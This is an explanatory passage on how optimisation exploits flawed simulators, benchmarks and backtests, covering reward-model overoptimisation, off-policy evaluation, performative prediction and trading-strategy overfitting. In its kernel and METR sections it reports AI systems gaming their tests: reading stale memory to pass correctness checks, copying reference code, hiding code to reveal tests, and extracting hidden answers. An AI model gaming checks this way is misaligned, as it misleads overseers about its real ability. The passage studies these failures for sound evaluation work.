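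*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The same formula used for reinforcement learning fit the results for these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much real improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the expected gain is at most

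σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others. On average, then, no policy can do better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of N normal draws, which also produced the optimizer's curse, is at most σ√(2 log N).

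Because of the logarithm, the data limit rises very slowly as data are added. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37 per cent. The logarithm also suggests that K should grow in line with the logarithm of the amount of data, since optimising harder than that risks over-optimisation.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores, and the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. A straight line in M fitted far worse. For the smallest reward models, though, the predicted curve could not be distinguished from plain log M. The experiments used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training new policies, so the law still needs testing on a full training loop.

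### Fast code that did nothing

Some of the clearest cases of exploitation come from software that writes GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. Faster kernels save computing time. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 kernel-writing tasks. Its test program compares each new kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and times both. The test program stands in for the applications where people would use the kernel.

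In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to propose kernels and an evolutionary search to improve the fastest ones. Sakana reported faster kernels for 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and at least 50 times for a few operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) noted that some of the kernels had already turned out to be bogus. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

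Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way a kernel can pass a correctness check without calculating anything. The test program reads the kernel's "output" from a reused area of memory. If a correct answer is still there from an earlier calculation, the kernel passes, and it is extremely fast. Other kernels call PyTorch's existing functions or contain new code that never runs.

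Sakana's researchers later measured the effect of exploitable benchmark flaws in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their improved system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with these flaws. Some fake kernels had passed the original checks with apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few such results can dominate an average. On a stricter benchmark with varied inputs, the system still made some operations up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

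Fake kernels are so fast that they rank at the top. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, so the fakes had to be screened out. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the kernels marked as correct and checked them for cheating, starting with the fastest, until one passed.

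Sakana's system searched for good kernels without retraining the language models, but training creates the same pressure. *Kevin* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 KernelBench tasks, and found that the model could trick the test program by copying the reference code. After the researchers added strict rules against such failures, training raised the share of correct kernels from 56 to 82 per cent. So a training loop can still work if its designers know about the exploits and block them, but these rules can't cover tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

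*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* looked at how the problem changes as optimisation continues. Three leading models worked on kernels and other algorithms over thousands of runs. The agents saw their scores on one set of tasks, and the researchers kept another set hidden to measure real improvement. After 10 steps of optimisation, 26.4 per cent of runs had improved on the visible tasks without improving on the hidden ones, and after 100 steps, 57.8 per cent had. The study counts all of these runs as reward hacking, which probably overstates how many involved a trick. A kernel that did well on the visible tests by chance, or that was tuned too closely to them without any trick, would also count, though its visible score would be just as misleading.

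### A score that depends on how cheating counts

By 2026, the best models were exploiting test environments often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

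METR's estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Other benchmarks and the long-term trend led it to think the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

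METR was testing models rather than training them, so this case does not show that optimisation against METR's tasks caused the cheating. METR adds that the wording of its prompts may affect how often a model cheats. In an automatic training loop, no investigators read through suspicious attempts. If the loop rewards whatever passes the tests, it counts every undetected exploit as a success, as in the last row of the table, and trains the model to do more of the same. Gao and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation because their models were too weak for it, but that assumption no longer looks safe.

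### Stopping early and distrusting high scores

If the real score rises before it falls, an obvious response is to stop training near the peak. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the real score at any given distance from the starting point, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

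It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the simulated score keeps rising after real performance has peaked. Testing the agent with real customers could reveal the peak, although agents can learn to exploit real users' ratings too. The formula from Aouad and colleagues might give a rough limit without such testing, but only if it holds for trained policies and human preferences.

Another response is to be pessimistic about behaviour that the simulator's data barely covers. Dann and colleagues describe two established methods. A developer can penalise actions that differ from those in the recorded data, or train several simulators (an ensemble) and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

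Suppose two refund agents are tested in the same five shop simulators. The first has success rates of 90, 88, 85, 60 and 52 per cent, and the second has 73, 72, 71, 70 and 69. The first agent has the higher average, 75 against 71. But it does much worse in two of the simulators than in the other three, which suggests that it is relying on something that only some of them allow. A cautious loop could score each agent by its lowest result and choose the second, whose lowest is 69 per cent against the first agent's 52.

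This works only if the simulators make different mistakes. If all five learned from the same conversations, and none included a fraudulent customer, all five may be wrong about fraud in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Pessimism can also block improvements, since a new and better way of handling refunds will look uncertain at first and may never be tried.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

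Dann and colleagues propose repairing the simulator where a policy could exploit it, instead of keeping the policy away from those places. An ordinary learned simulator tries to predict well on average. Theirs tries to make the largest sim-to-real gap as small as possible:

minimise, over simulators, the maximum over policies p of |J_real(p) − J_sim(p)|

This is a game between two players. One looks for the policy that the simulator scores least accurately, and the other changes the simulator so that it scores that policy accurately. A simulator that does well in this game need not be realistic in every respect. For example, it need not reproduce the random static on a television in the background, because the static doesn't affect any policy's score.

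Searching through all policies for the worst gap would be impractical, so they use a substitute. They prove that the worst gap is at most a constant times the largest total of one-step errors that any policy can accumulate in the real environment. (The proof assumes that predicted scores don't change too abruptly between similar states.) Finding large errors then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. The method repeats four steps:

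1. A second network, called the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones.
2. The simulator learns to produce outcomes that the critic can't distinguish from real ones.
3. An adversarial policy learns to reach situations where the critic still finds large errors.
4. That policy acts in the real environment, and the simulator trains on the new data.

The researchers first tested the accuracy of such simulators on five control tasks, including swinging a pendulum and making a simple two-legged model run. The initial training data contained few examples of difficult moments, such as a foot hitting the ground. At those moments, simulators trained in the standard way had errors 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as those of the new simulators. Average error fell in four tasks but rose in the pendulum task, where the new simulator was better at the difficult moments and worse at the ordinary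 ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the standard simulators learned only from the initial data, while the new method could collect more data where its simulators were weak.

A second experiment is more convincing. Both methods had a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator for each of four tasks, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. The policies trained in the adversarial method's simulators came close to the best possible score in the real environment on all four tasks. The standard method collected its data by pursuing the task's own reward, and policies trained in its simulators failed on three.

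These results cover only continuous control, meaning tasks where the actions are quantities such as forces. The "real" environment was a physics program, and Dann and colleagues leave language models to future work. The method also needs an environment where the adversary can safely try strange actions a very large number of times. A shop using it would have to let the adversary try odd refund decisions on actual customers, because the simulator gets their reactions wrong.

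## What historical records cannot say about actions nobody took

Few shops would let an adversary try odd refund decisions on their customers, but most have years of records of their own clerks' decisions. A backtest uses such records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. This has a clear advantage over simulation because the customers are real. But when the new policy would have acted differently from the clerk, the records don't show what would have happened next.

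If the new agent offers Mei Davis a refund where the clerk offered an exchange, her next recorded message may accept an exchange that the agent never offered. If the program replays that message anyway, the agent's score depends on how well it handles confusion that the real customer never had. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test for voice assistants, avoids this "conversation drift" by giving every model the whole recorded conversation and grading only its reply to the last turn.

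An engineer might instead look up how other customers reacted to refunds, but the clerks had reasons for choosing who got one. If they gave refunds mostly to angry customers and exchanges mostly to calm ones, the records might show 60 per cent of customers satisfied after a refund and 85 per cent after an exchange. Exchanges wouldn't necessarily work better, because the angry customers might have liked an exchange even less.

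Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. The goal is to estimate J(p), the new policy's expected score, from episodes logged under an older policy b. Averaging the logged rewards estimates J(b), the older policy's expected score, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this average is a severely biased estimate of J(p).

### Keeping only the matches

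The problem has a neat solution if the old policy chose at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed it for the front page of Yahoo, which featured one article from a pool of about 20. For some visitors, Yahoo picked the article at random and recorded whether they clicked on it. The replay method goes through these visits in order:

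1. It gives the new policy the recorded information about the visitor, and the policy picks an article.
2. If the visitor actually saw that article, the method keeps the visit and counts the click, or the lack of one.
3. If the visitor saw a different article, the method discards the visit and moves on.

When each of K articles is equally likely to be shown, every visit has a 1/K chance of being kept, regardless of the visitor or the policy's choice. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample, and the record shows how each of those visitors responded to the article the policy chose. Li and colleagues prove that replay gives the same results on average as a live test if visits are independent and come from an unchanging population. Collecting T matches takes KT visits on average, so their main file of about 40 million visits would yield about 2 million matches.

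They also checked the method against live results. The replayed and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for a whole policy on each day. The researchers counted consecutive views of one article by one person as a single visit, because people who see the same article repeatedly may become less likely to click on it.

Discarding visits is also a problem for policies that learn as they go. News articles stay active for a few hours to two days, and their click rates fall over that time. A policy that gets only one visit in 20 has far less chance to learn about an article before it disappears than it would on the live page. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) criticises replay for speeding up time in this way and points out that a longer log doesn't help because it contains different articles.

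Replay works on news because each visit involves only one decision. A refund conversation involves several, and a recorded conversation is usable only if the new agent's choices match the clerk's on all of them. If each conversation has 5 decisions and the clerk chose each time from 10 equally likely actions, the chance of a full match is 1 in 10⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so a million recorded conversations yield about 10 usable ones. If the agent's true success rate is 70 per cent, an estimate from 10 conversations has a standard error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 210 million recorded conversations.

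Even this is optimistic, because clerks don't choose at random, and written replies vary so much that two will almost never match word for word. The shop would have to group replies into types, such as "offers an exchange", and ignore the difference between a kind offer and a curt one.

### Weighting the records

Importance weighting doesn't require an exact match. It uses every episode and gives more weight to those that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of an episode multiplies one ratio for each decision:

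w = p(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × p(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × p(a_H|s_H)/b(a_H|s_H)

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation s, b(a|s) is the same for the old policy, and H is the number of decisions. The estimate of J(p) is the average of weight times reward. If clerks offered an exchange 20 per cent of the time and the new agent would offer one 80 per cent of the time, each recorded exchange gets a weight of 4. Exchanges then make up 80 per cent of the total weight, which matches the new agent's rate.

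The method requires the probability that a clerk would choose each action, which few shops record. It also can't evaluate an action that the clerks never took. If no clerk was allowed to refund a faulty chair without taking it back, the file contains no information about how customers would respond to that offer.

Long conversations add a further problem because the ratios from each decision multiply to give an episode's weight. Suppose that at every decision the clerks chose each of two actions half the time, while the new agent picks one of them 80 per cent of the time. Each ratio is then 1.6 or 0.4. The average weight stays at 1, but after many decisions a few very large weights account for most of that average. The average squared ratio is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36, so the average squared weight after H decisions is 1.36^H. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded episodes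 by this figure gives the number of live episodes that would be equally informative.

| Decisions per conversation | Average squared weight | Live conversations that a million records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 215,000 |
| 10 | 22 | 46,000 |
| 20 | 469 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | less than 1 |

More refined versions of the method can have the same problem. One weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, and another divides by the sum of the weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of the first can grow in proportion to 2^H, and so can the number of episodes the second needs. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives conditions under which some refinements replace exponential growth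 with much slower growth, but also shows that these refinements don't always reduce the variance.

These results show what can happen, but small changes to a policy are much easier to evaluate. If the new agent differs from the clerks at only one of 20 decisions, the other 19 ratios are 1, so the weights stay moderate.

A doubly robust estimator reduces the variance by adding a model that predicts the reward. For a single decision, it averages this quantity over the log:

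q(s, p) + w × (r − q(s, a))

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy. The second corrects it with the model's error on the action the clerk took. Suppose clerks offered exchanges at random in 20 per cent of cases, and the new agent would always offer one. The model predicts that 70 per cent of customers will be satisfied with an exchange, but in the log only 60 per cent were. Exchanges have a weight of 5 and all other actions a weight of 0, so the average correction is 0.2 × 5 × (−10) = −10 points, and the estimate falls to the correct 60 per cent. If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero even with the wrong weights. The estimator is right on average if either the model or the weights are right, but it can fail if both are wrong.

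*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies such an estimator to the logs of a health coach that chooses a tool and a style for each reply. The researchers had to estimate the old policy's action probabilities from its behaviour, and their pilot covered only 23 sessions. They evaluate each turn as a separate decision and don't claim to measure a policy's long-term value. This is sensible, because a doubly robust estimator for a whole conversation would have to multiply the ratios again.

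*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* proposes another way to avoid the weights, by training a world model on the log and letting the new policy act in it. This brings back the errors that grow over simulated steps.

### When the policy changes the environment

All these methods assume that the environment stays the same when the new policy replaces the old one, which is often false. An investor who buys a few shares will probably pay close to the recorded price, but a fund that buys a tenth of a day's trading volume will push the price up, an effect traders call market impact. The recorded prices don't include this effect because the fund wasn't buying that day, so a backtest that ignores it overstates the profit.

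In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy, now known as the Lucas critique. A statistical model of the economy describes how people behaved under past policies, but people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In some periods, for example, unemployment was lower when inflation was high. But if a government keeps inflation high to exploit this pattern, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and much of the reduction in unemployment disappears.

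In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general form. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, Z for a case it handles, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on that case. The model's "performative risk" is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once the model is in use. A backtest calculates the same average over cases from D(θ_old), the distribution that arose under the old model.

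Their example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that in one group the default rate is 6 per cent plus 0.4 times the rate the bank predicts. The bank used to predict 5 per cent, so 8 per cent defaulted. A new model trained on these records predicts 8 per cent, which matches them exactly in a backtest. Once the bank uses the model to set interest rates, 9.2 per cent default. Retraining raises the prediction to 9.2 per cent and the default rate to about 9.7 per cent, and further rounds push both towards 10 per cent.

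At 10 per cent the model is "performatively stable", meaning that no other prediction would better fit the data the model produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this convergence result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously. But stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The bank's forecasts are now accurate, yet more of its customers default than before. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable points settle on the point with the highest performative risk.

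### Where replay is sound

Replay works for any policy, with no matching or weighting, if the agent can't affect the uncertain part of the world and known rules determine the rest. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, formalise this condition. In slightly simplified notation, the next state is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, ξ_t)

Here x_t is the part of the state that the agent can affect, a_t is its action, and ξ_t is an outside input that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If we know the function f and the reward rule, we can calculate the reward any policy would have produced from a recorded sequence of outside inputs.

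Stock control comes close to meeting this condition. Suppose a shop started with 10 water bottles, and customers wanted 8 in the first week and 7 in the second. After the first week, 2 were left. The manager ordered 3 more, so the shop had 5 to sell in the second week and was 2 short. Under a new policy of ordering 6, the shop would have had 8, sold 7 and kept 1. Subtraction gives the answer because the size of the order didn't affect how many bottles customers wanted.

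The record still omits demand that the shop couldn't meet. The shop ran out in the second week, so the record shows 5 sales, although customers wanted 7 bottles. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) estimates this missing demand at Amazon from visits to product pages. If 40 people looked at the bottle after it sold out, and 5 per cent of visitors normally buy one, the corrected demand is 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 7.

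They also prove how accurate such backtests are. With N independent products, M candidate policies and T weeks, the error for every policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

T × (R_max − R_min) × √(log(2M/δ) / (2N))

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards. For 80,000 products, 1,000 policies, 19 weeks and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.8 per cent of the range of possible totals. The bound grows in proportion to the number of weeks instead of exponentially. (If some demand has to be reconstructed, the reconstruction error adds to it.) The true error is probably larger, because a holiday or a recession affects many products at once, so they aren't really independent.

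Madeka and colleagues trained a policy by replaying 104 weeks of data and tested it on a later 19-week period. Starting from the stock levels left by a standard ordering rule, the new policy earned 79 per cent as much as an imaginary policy that knew the future, compared with 65 per cent for the standard rule. They then ran a 26-week live trial that randomly assigned 10,000 products to the new policy or the existing system. The new policy held about 12 per cent less stock (plus or minus 6), with no detectable change in revenue. The trial is strong evidence that a policy trained on replayed records can work in the real world.

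Their simulator was still imperfect because it assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order. They warn that an error like this could reverse a comparison between policies. If deliveries sometimes fall short, a policy that always buys too much may do better in reality than in the backtest. They suggest continually recalibrating the simulator against reality.

Alibaba uses a similar approach on a larger scale. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, report that by October 2025 their policy controlled all stock that Alibaba manages on its shopping platform Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The evidence for its benefits is weaker than Amazon's:

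- In a 2024 pilot, the average time that items spent in stock fell by 9.5 days compared with other products. But Alibaba had picked products with serious problems, and some of these would probably have improved anyway.
- After the main rollout in April 2025, the average time in stock was 1 day shorter for imported products and 2 days shorter for domestic ones than under the old policies, with no clear change in how often products ran out. The figures for the old policies came from replaying that month's events, so this comparison is itself a backtest, though of the sound kind.

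In cloud computing, too, an operator's choice of which server hosts a customer's virtual machine has little effect on what customers request next. Sinclair and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, replaying real requests from a large cloud provider, and it beat the provider's existing rules by 0.1 to 5 per cent.

Even a good replay covers only what happened. Amazon's products compete for warehouse space, and the historical record contains only one sequence of limits on that space. In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) therefore generate many plausible sequences and test policies on them.

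The outside inputs may also depend on the agent more than they seem to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers replaying a queue of programming jobs to compare ways of scheduling them. The log omits work that someone rejected before it entered the queue, and sending jobs to a different model can change which jobs people submit. The guide recommends testing the policy on a later period that wasn't used to develop it, then introducing it in stages. The refund shop could replay the times when customers wrote in to plan how many conversations it must handle at once, but the shop can't learn from those records what the customers would say to a different agent.

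### Replaying one reply at a time

Some useful questions don't depend on what the customer says next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take recent conversations with one of OpenAI's models, remove the last reply and have a new model write another. They then measure how often the new replies contain undesired behaviour. This doesn't require knowing how the user would have reacted to the new reply, which the records can't show. The refund shop could use the same method to check whether a new agent's next message would break the rules on returns.

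OpenAI can also check the forecasts from this kind of replay by measuring the same behaviour in real conversations after the release. In tests with GPT-5 models, replay predicted error trends correctly 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting a trend is easier than predicting an exact rate, but few of the simulated scores in earlier sections have been tested in a comparable way. The replayed conversations need to be recent, because OpenAI warns that older public ones may not produce the same failures.

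The earlier part of each conversation still comes from an old model, and this can change the results. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) took five long role-playing conversations, kept the user's messages and the plot fixed, and rewrote the AI character's earlier lines in a better and a worse style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models continued the better-written versions, and below it when they continued the worse-written ones. In *TurnFlow* (2026), replaying user messages from another model's conversations substantially raised or lowered scores, depending on which model had taken part in the original.

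Developers can replay the work of software agents too. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes "mock replay", in which a new model works through an old investigation and receives the same tool outputs the old model received. This shows whether the new model draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. But the recording doesn't contain results for searches the old model never ran, such as a search of a different log file, so mock replay can't show whether the new model would have investigated better.

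Evaluating more than one reply to the same message requires user reactions that the records don't contain. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) starts from real conversations and has a simulated user continue them. The simulator had already reproduced the results of real A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system. Even so, the researchers don't assume that it stays accurate when the agent behaves in new ways. They use it only to screen candidates, then check with live users that the change goes in the predicted direction.

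## How backtests leak the future and reward repeated attempts

Investors have used backtests longer than almost anyone else, and they have unusually good records. Exchanges store every price, and small trades barely change those prices. Yet strategies that did well in backtests often do badly afterwards. Sometimes the researcher tried many strategies and kept the best, so its score was mostly luck. In other cases, the test included information from after the decision date, which is called a look-ahead leak.

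### The best of 45 worthless strategies

Investors usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its average gain with how much the gains vary:

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe asset such as a government note, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats the safe asset by an average of 0.5 per cent a month, with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 × √12, or about 0.69. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, calculated that a fund holding the S&P 500 index of large US companies had a ratio of 0.42 for 2007 to 2016 and 0.85 for 2017 to 2025.

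A few years of returns give only a rough estimate of a strategy's Sharpe ratio. If the true ratio is zero, the estimate from y years of data has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 1 for one year and 0.45 for five. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out what this means for a researcher who tries many strategies. The highest of 45 independent normal draws is on average about 2.24 standard deviations above the mean. So if someone backtests 45 worthless strategies on five years of data, the best one will on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.24 × 0.45 = 1.0, even though its expected future gain is zero.

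With two years of data, the best of 7 worthless strategies can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. With 1,000 strategies, it takes nearly 11 years of data to bring the expected best down to 1. These figures assume the strategies are independent, so fifty variants of one idea count as far fewer than fifty independent ones.

Bailey and colleagues also ran the experiment on prices that they knew contained no pattern. They generated about four years of daily prices as a random walk and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggers a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. That made 8,800 combinations. The winner bought on the eleventh business day of each month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1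 per cent. (Many of the rules overlap, so the result is about what one would expect from the best of 100 independent strategies.)

The winning rule's later performance can even be negative. If prices tend to return to a long-run level, the rule that gained most from a chance rise is likely to lose when the rise reverses.

Holding back data for a final test helps only if the researcher uses that data once. Someone who tests 20 worthless strategies with a 5 per cent false-positive rate should expect one to pass. Bailey and colleagues compare leaving trials unreported to an old fraud in which a manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month after that, the manager does the same with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

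### Charging a search for its size

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for the number of attempts. An ordinary test asks whether a strategy's Sharpe ratio is convincingly above zero. The deflated version asks whether it is convincingly above the best result that luck would produce in a search of the same size. That threshold is

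SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

where N is the number of strategies tried, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N normal draws. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + (γ₄ − 1) SR² / 4) )

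with T returns whose skewness is γ₃ and whose kurtosis is γ₄. (In both formulas the Sharpe ratios are per period, not per year.) The denominator increases the uncertainty for strategies that usually make small gains and occasionally suffer a huge loss. Despite its name, the result is a probability between 0 and 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

Gencay applied this test to an AI system that searches for strategies. In the main experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, 99 of them valid. A program backtested each one on large US companies from 2017 to 2021 and logged it. Including a few reference strategies, the log contained 102 trials. The best proposal bet against recent price moves and used trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts.

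The threshold Sharpe ratio for 102 trials was 1.21. The best strategy exceeded it by 0.48, or about 1.07 standard errors over five years, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. If it had been the only strategy tried, the same backtest would have scored above 0.99. The lower score was justified, because from 2022 to 2025 the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It returned 4.7 per cent in those four years, while holding all the shares returned 40.8 per cent.

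Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the threshold by a factor of only about 1.5, provided that the strategies' Sharpe ratios vary as much as before. A single idea written down in advance has a threshold of zero. Counting every trial matters more than the size of the search, and an AI agent can easily run dozens of backtests before its operator sees one result. Gencay's program sends every candidate through the same logged step for this reason. But a log can't include other people's trials. GPT-4.1's training text probably included decades of writing about which strategies had worked, so the count of 102 is likely too low.

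### Does the winner stay ahead?

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, approach the problem from another direction, by testing whether the search tends to pick strategies that stay good. The calculation, in the form that Gencay uses, goes as follows:

1. Put the past returns of all the candidates side by side and cut the period into 16 blocks of equal length.
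2. Choose 8 blocks for selection and leave the other 8 for checking. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each way, find the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks.
4. Find that candidate's rank ω in the checking blocks, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and calculate λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). This is negative whenever the winner has dropped below the median.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of the 12,870 ways in which λ is zero or less.

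A value of 0.5 means the selected strategy is as likely to finish in the bottom half as in the top half. In a search by Gencay over 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, the value was 0.80. The AI agent's best strategy in that search had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, which fell to −0.23 in later years.

However, the value was 0.01 for the 102 trials on US shares, even though the winner later collapsed. Gencay attributes this to most of the other candidates losing money, so the winner could keep its rank without keeping its profit. For any search, the method also can't detect later changes in how the market behaves, because all 16 blocks come from the period the search used.

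### What happened to 888 real backtests

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies from Quantopian, a former website where people wrote and backtested trading programs. According to LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Each measure of backtest performance explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in later performance. Strategies with higher annual returns in the backtest did slightly worse afterwards.

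Overfitting is probably part of the reason, but so is the short follow-up. Over nine months, luck alone gives measured Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew them all could have explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the later results. The comparison shows that investors could not have used these backtests to choose a strategy for the next nine months, but it is weaker evidence of how many of the strategies were worthless.

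### A leak that passes the tests

The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting both assume that each backtest used only information available at the time. To test what happens when this is false, Gencay built a strategy that used each share's return for the next day. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00. Its Sharpe ratio was 51.5 in the held-back later period because the leak was there too, so holding back data does not protect against an error that affects all the data.

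Accidental leaks usually produce smaller gains that are more believable than a Sharpe ratio of 35, which anyone with experience would reject. A common leak comes from matching news to prices by calendar date. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the stock market closes. Matching by date pairs this news with that day's 16:00 closing price, so the backtest can buy at a price that investors set before they knew the news.

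*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect with a simple rule on data from January to November 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its forecast, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. The table gives the average profit per trade in basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent).

| How the backtest uses the news | All trades | Headlines published after the close |
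|---|---|---|
| Matches by date, trades from close to close | 32.0 | 103.0 |
| Replays by publication time, trades from the next opening | −6.7 | −8.3 |

Trades on the 178 headlines published after the close made more than the total profit in the first row, so the remaining trades lost money on average. In the second row, the rule both sees the news later and trades later. The time of the trade seems to matter more. Wang also gave AI agents the evening's headlines early but made them pay the next morning's opening price. The price had already moved by then, and the agents' returns showed no measurable improvement.

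The same kind of mistake could make a refund agent look better than it is. If the order records in its backtest already showed that a customer's bank later reversed a payment, the agent would seem very good at recognising fraud.

The choice of companies can also leak information about the future. Wang's test uses 56 companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1 per cent in 2020, compared with 17.2 per cent for an S&P 500 fund, but nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would still be among the largest in 2026. Wang reports this as a limitation. Gencay's share data have a milder form of the same problem, because they use a current list of companies that includes only eight that left the market during the period.

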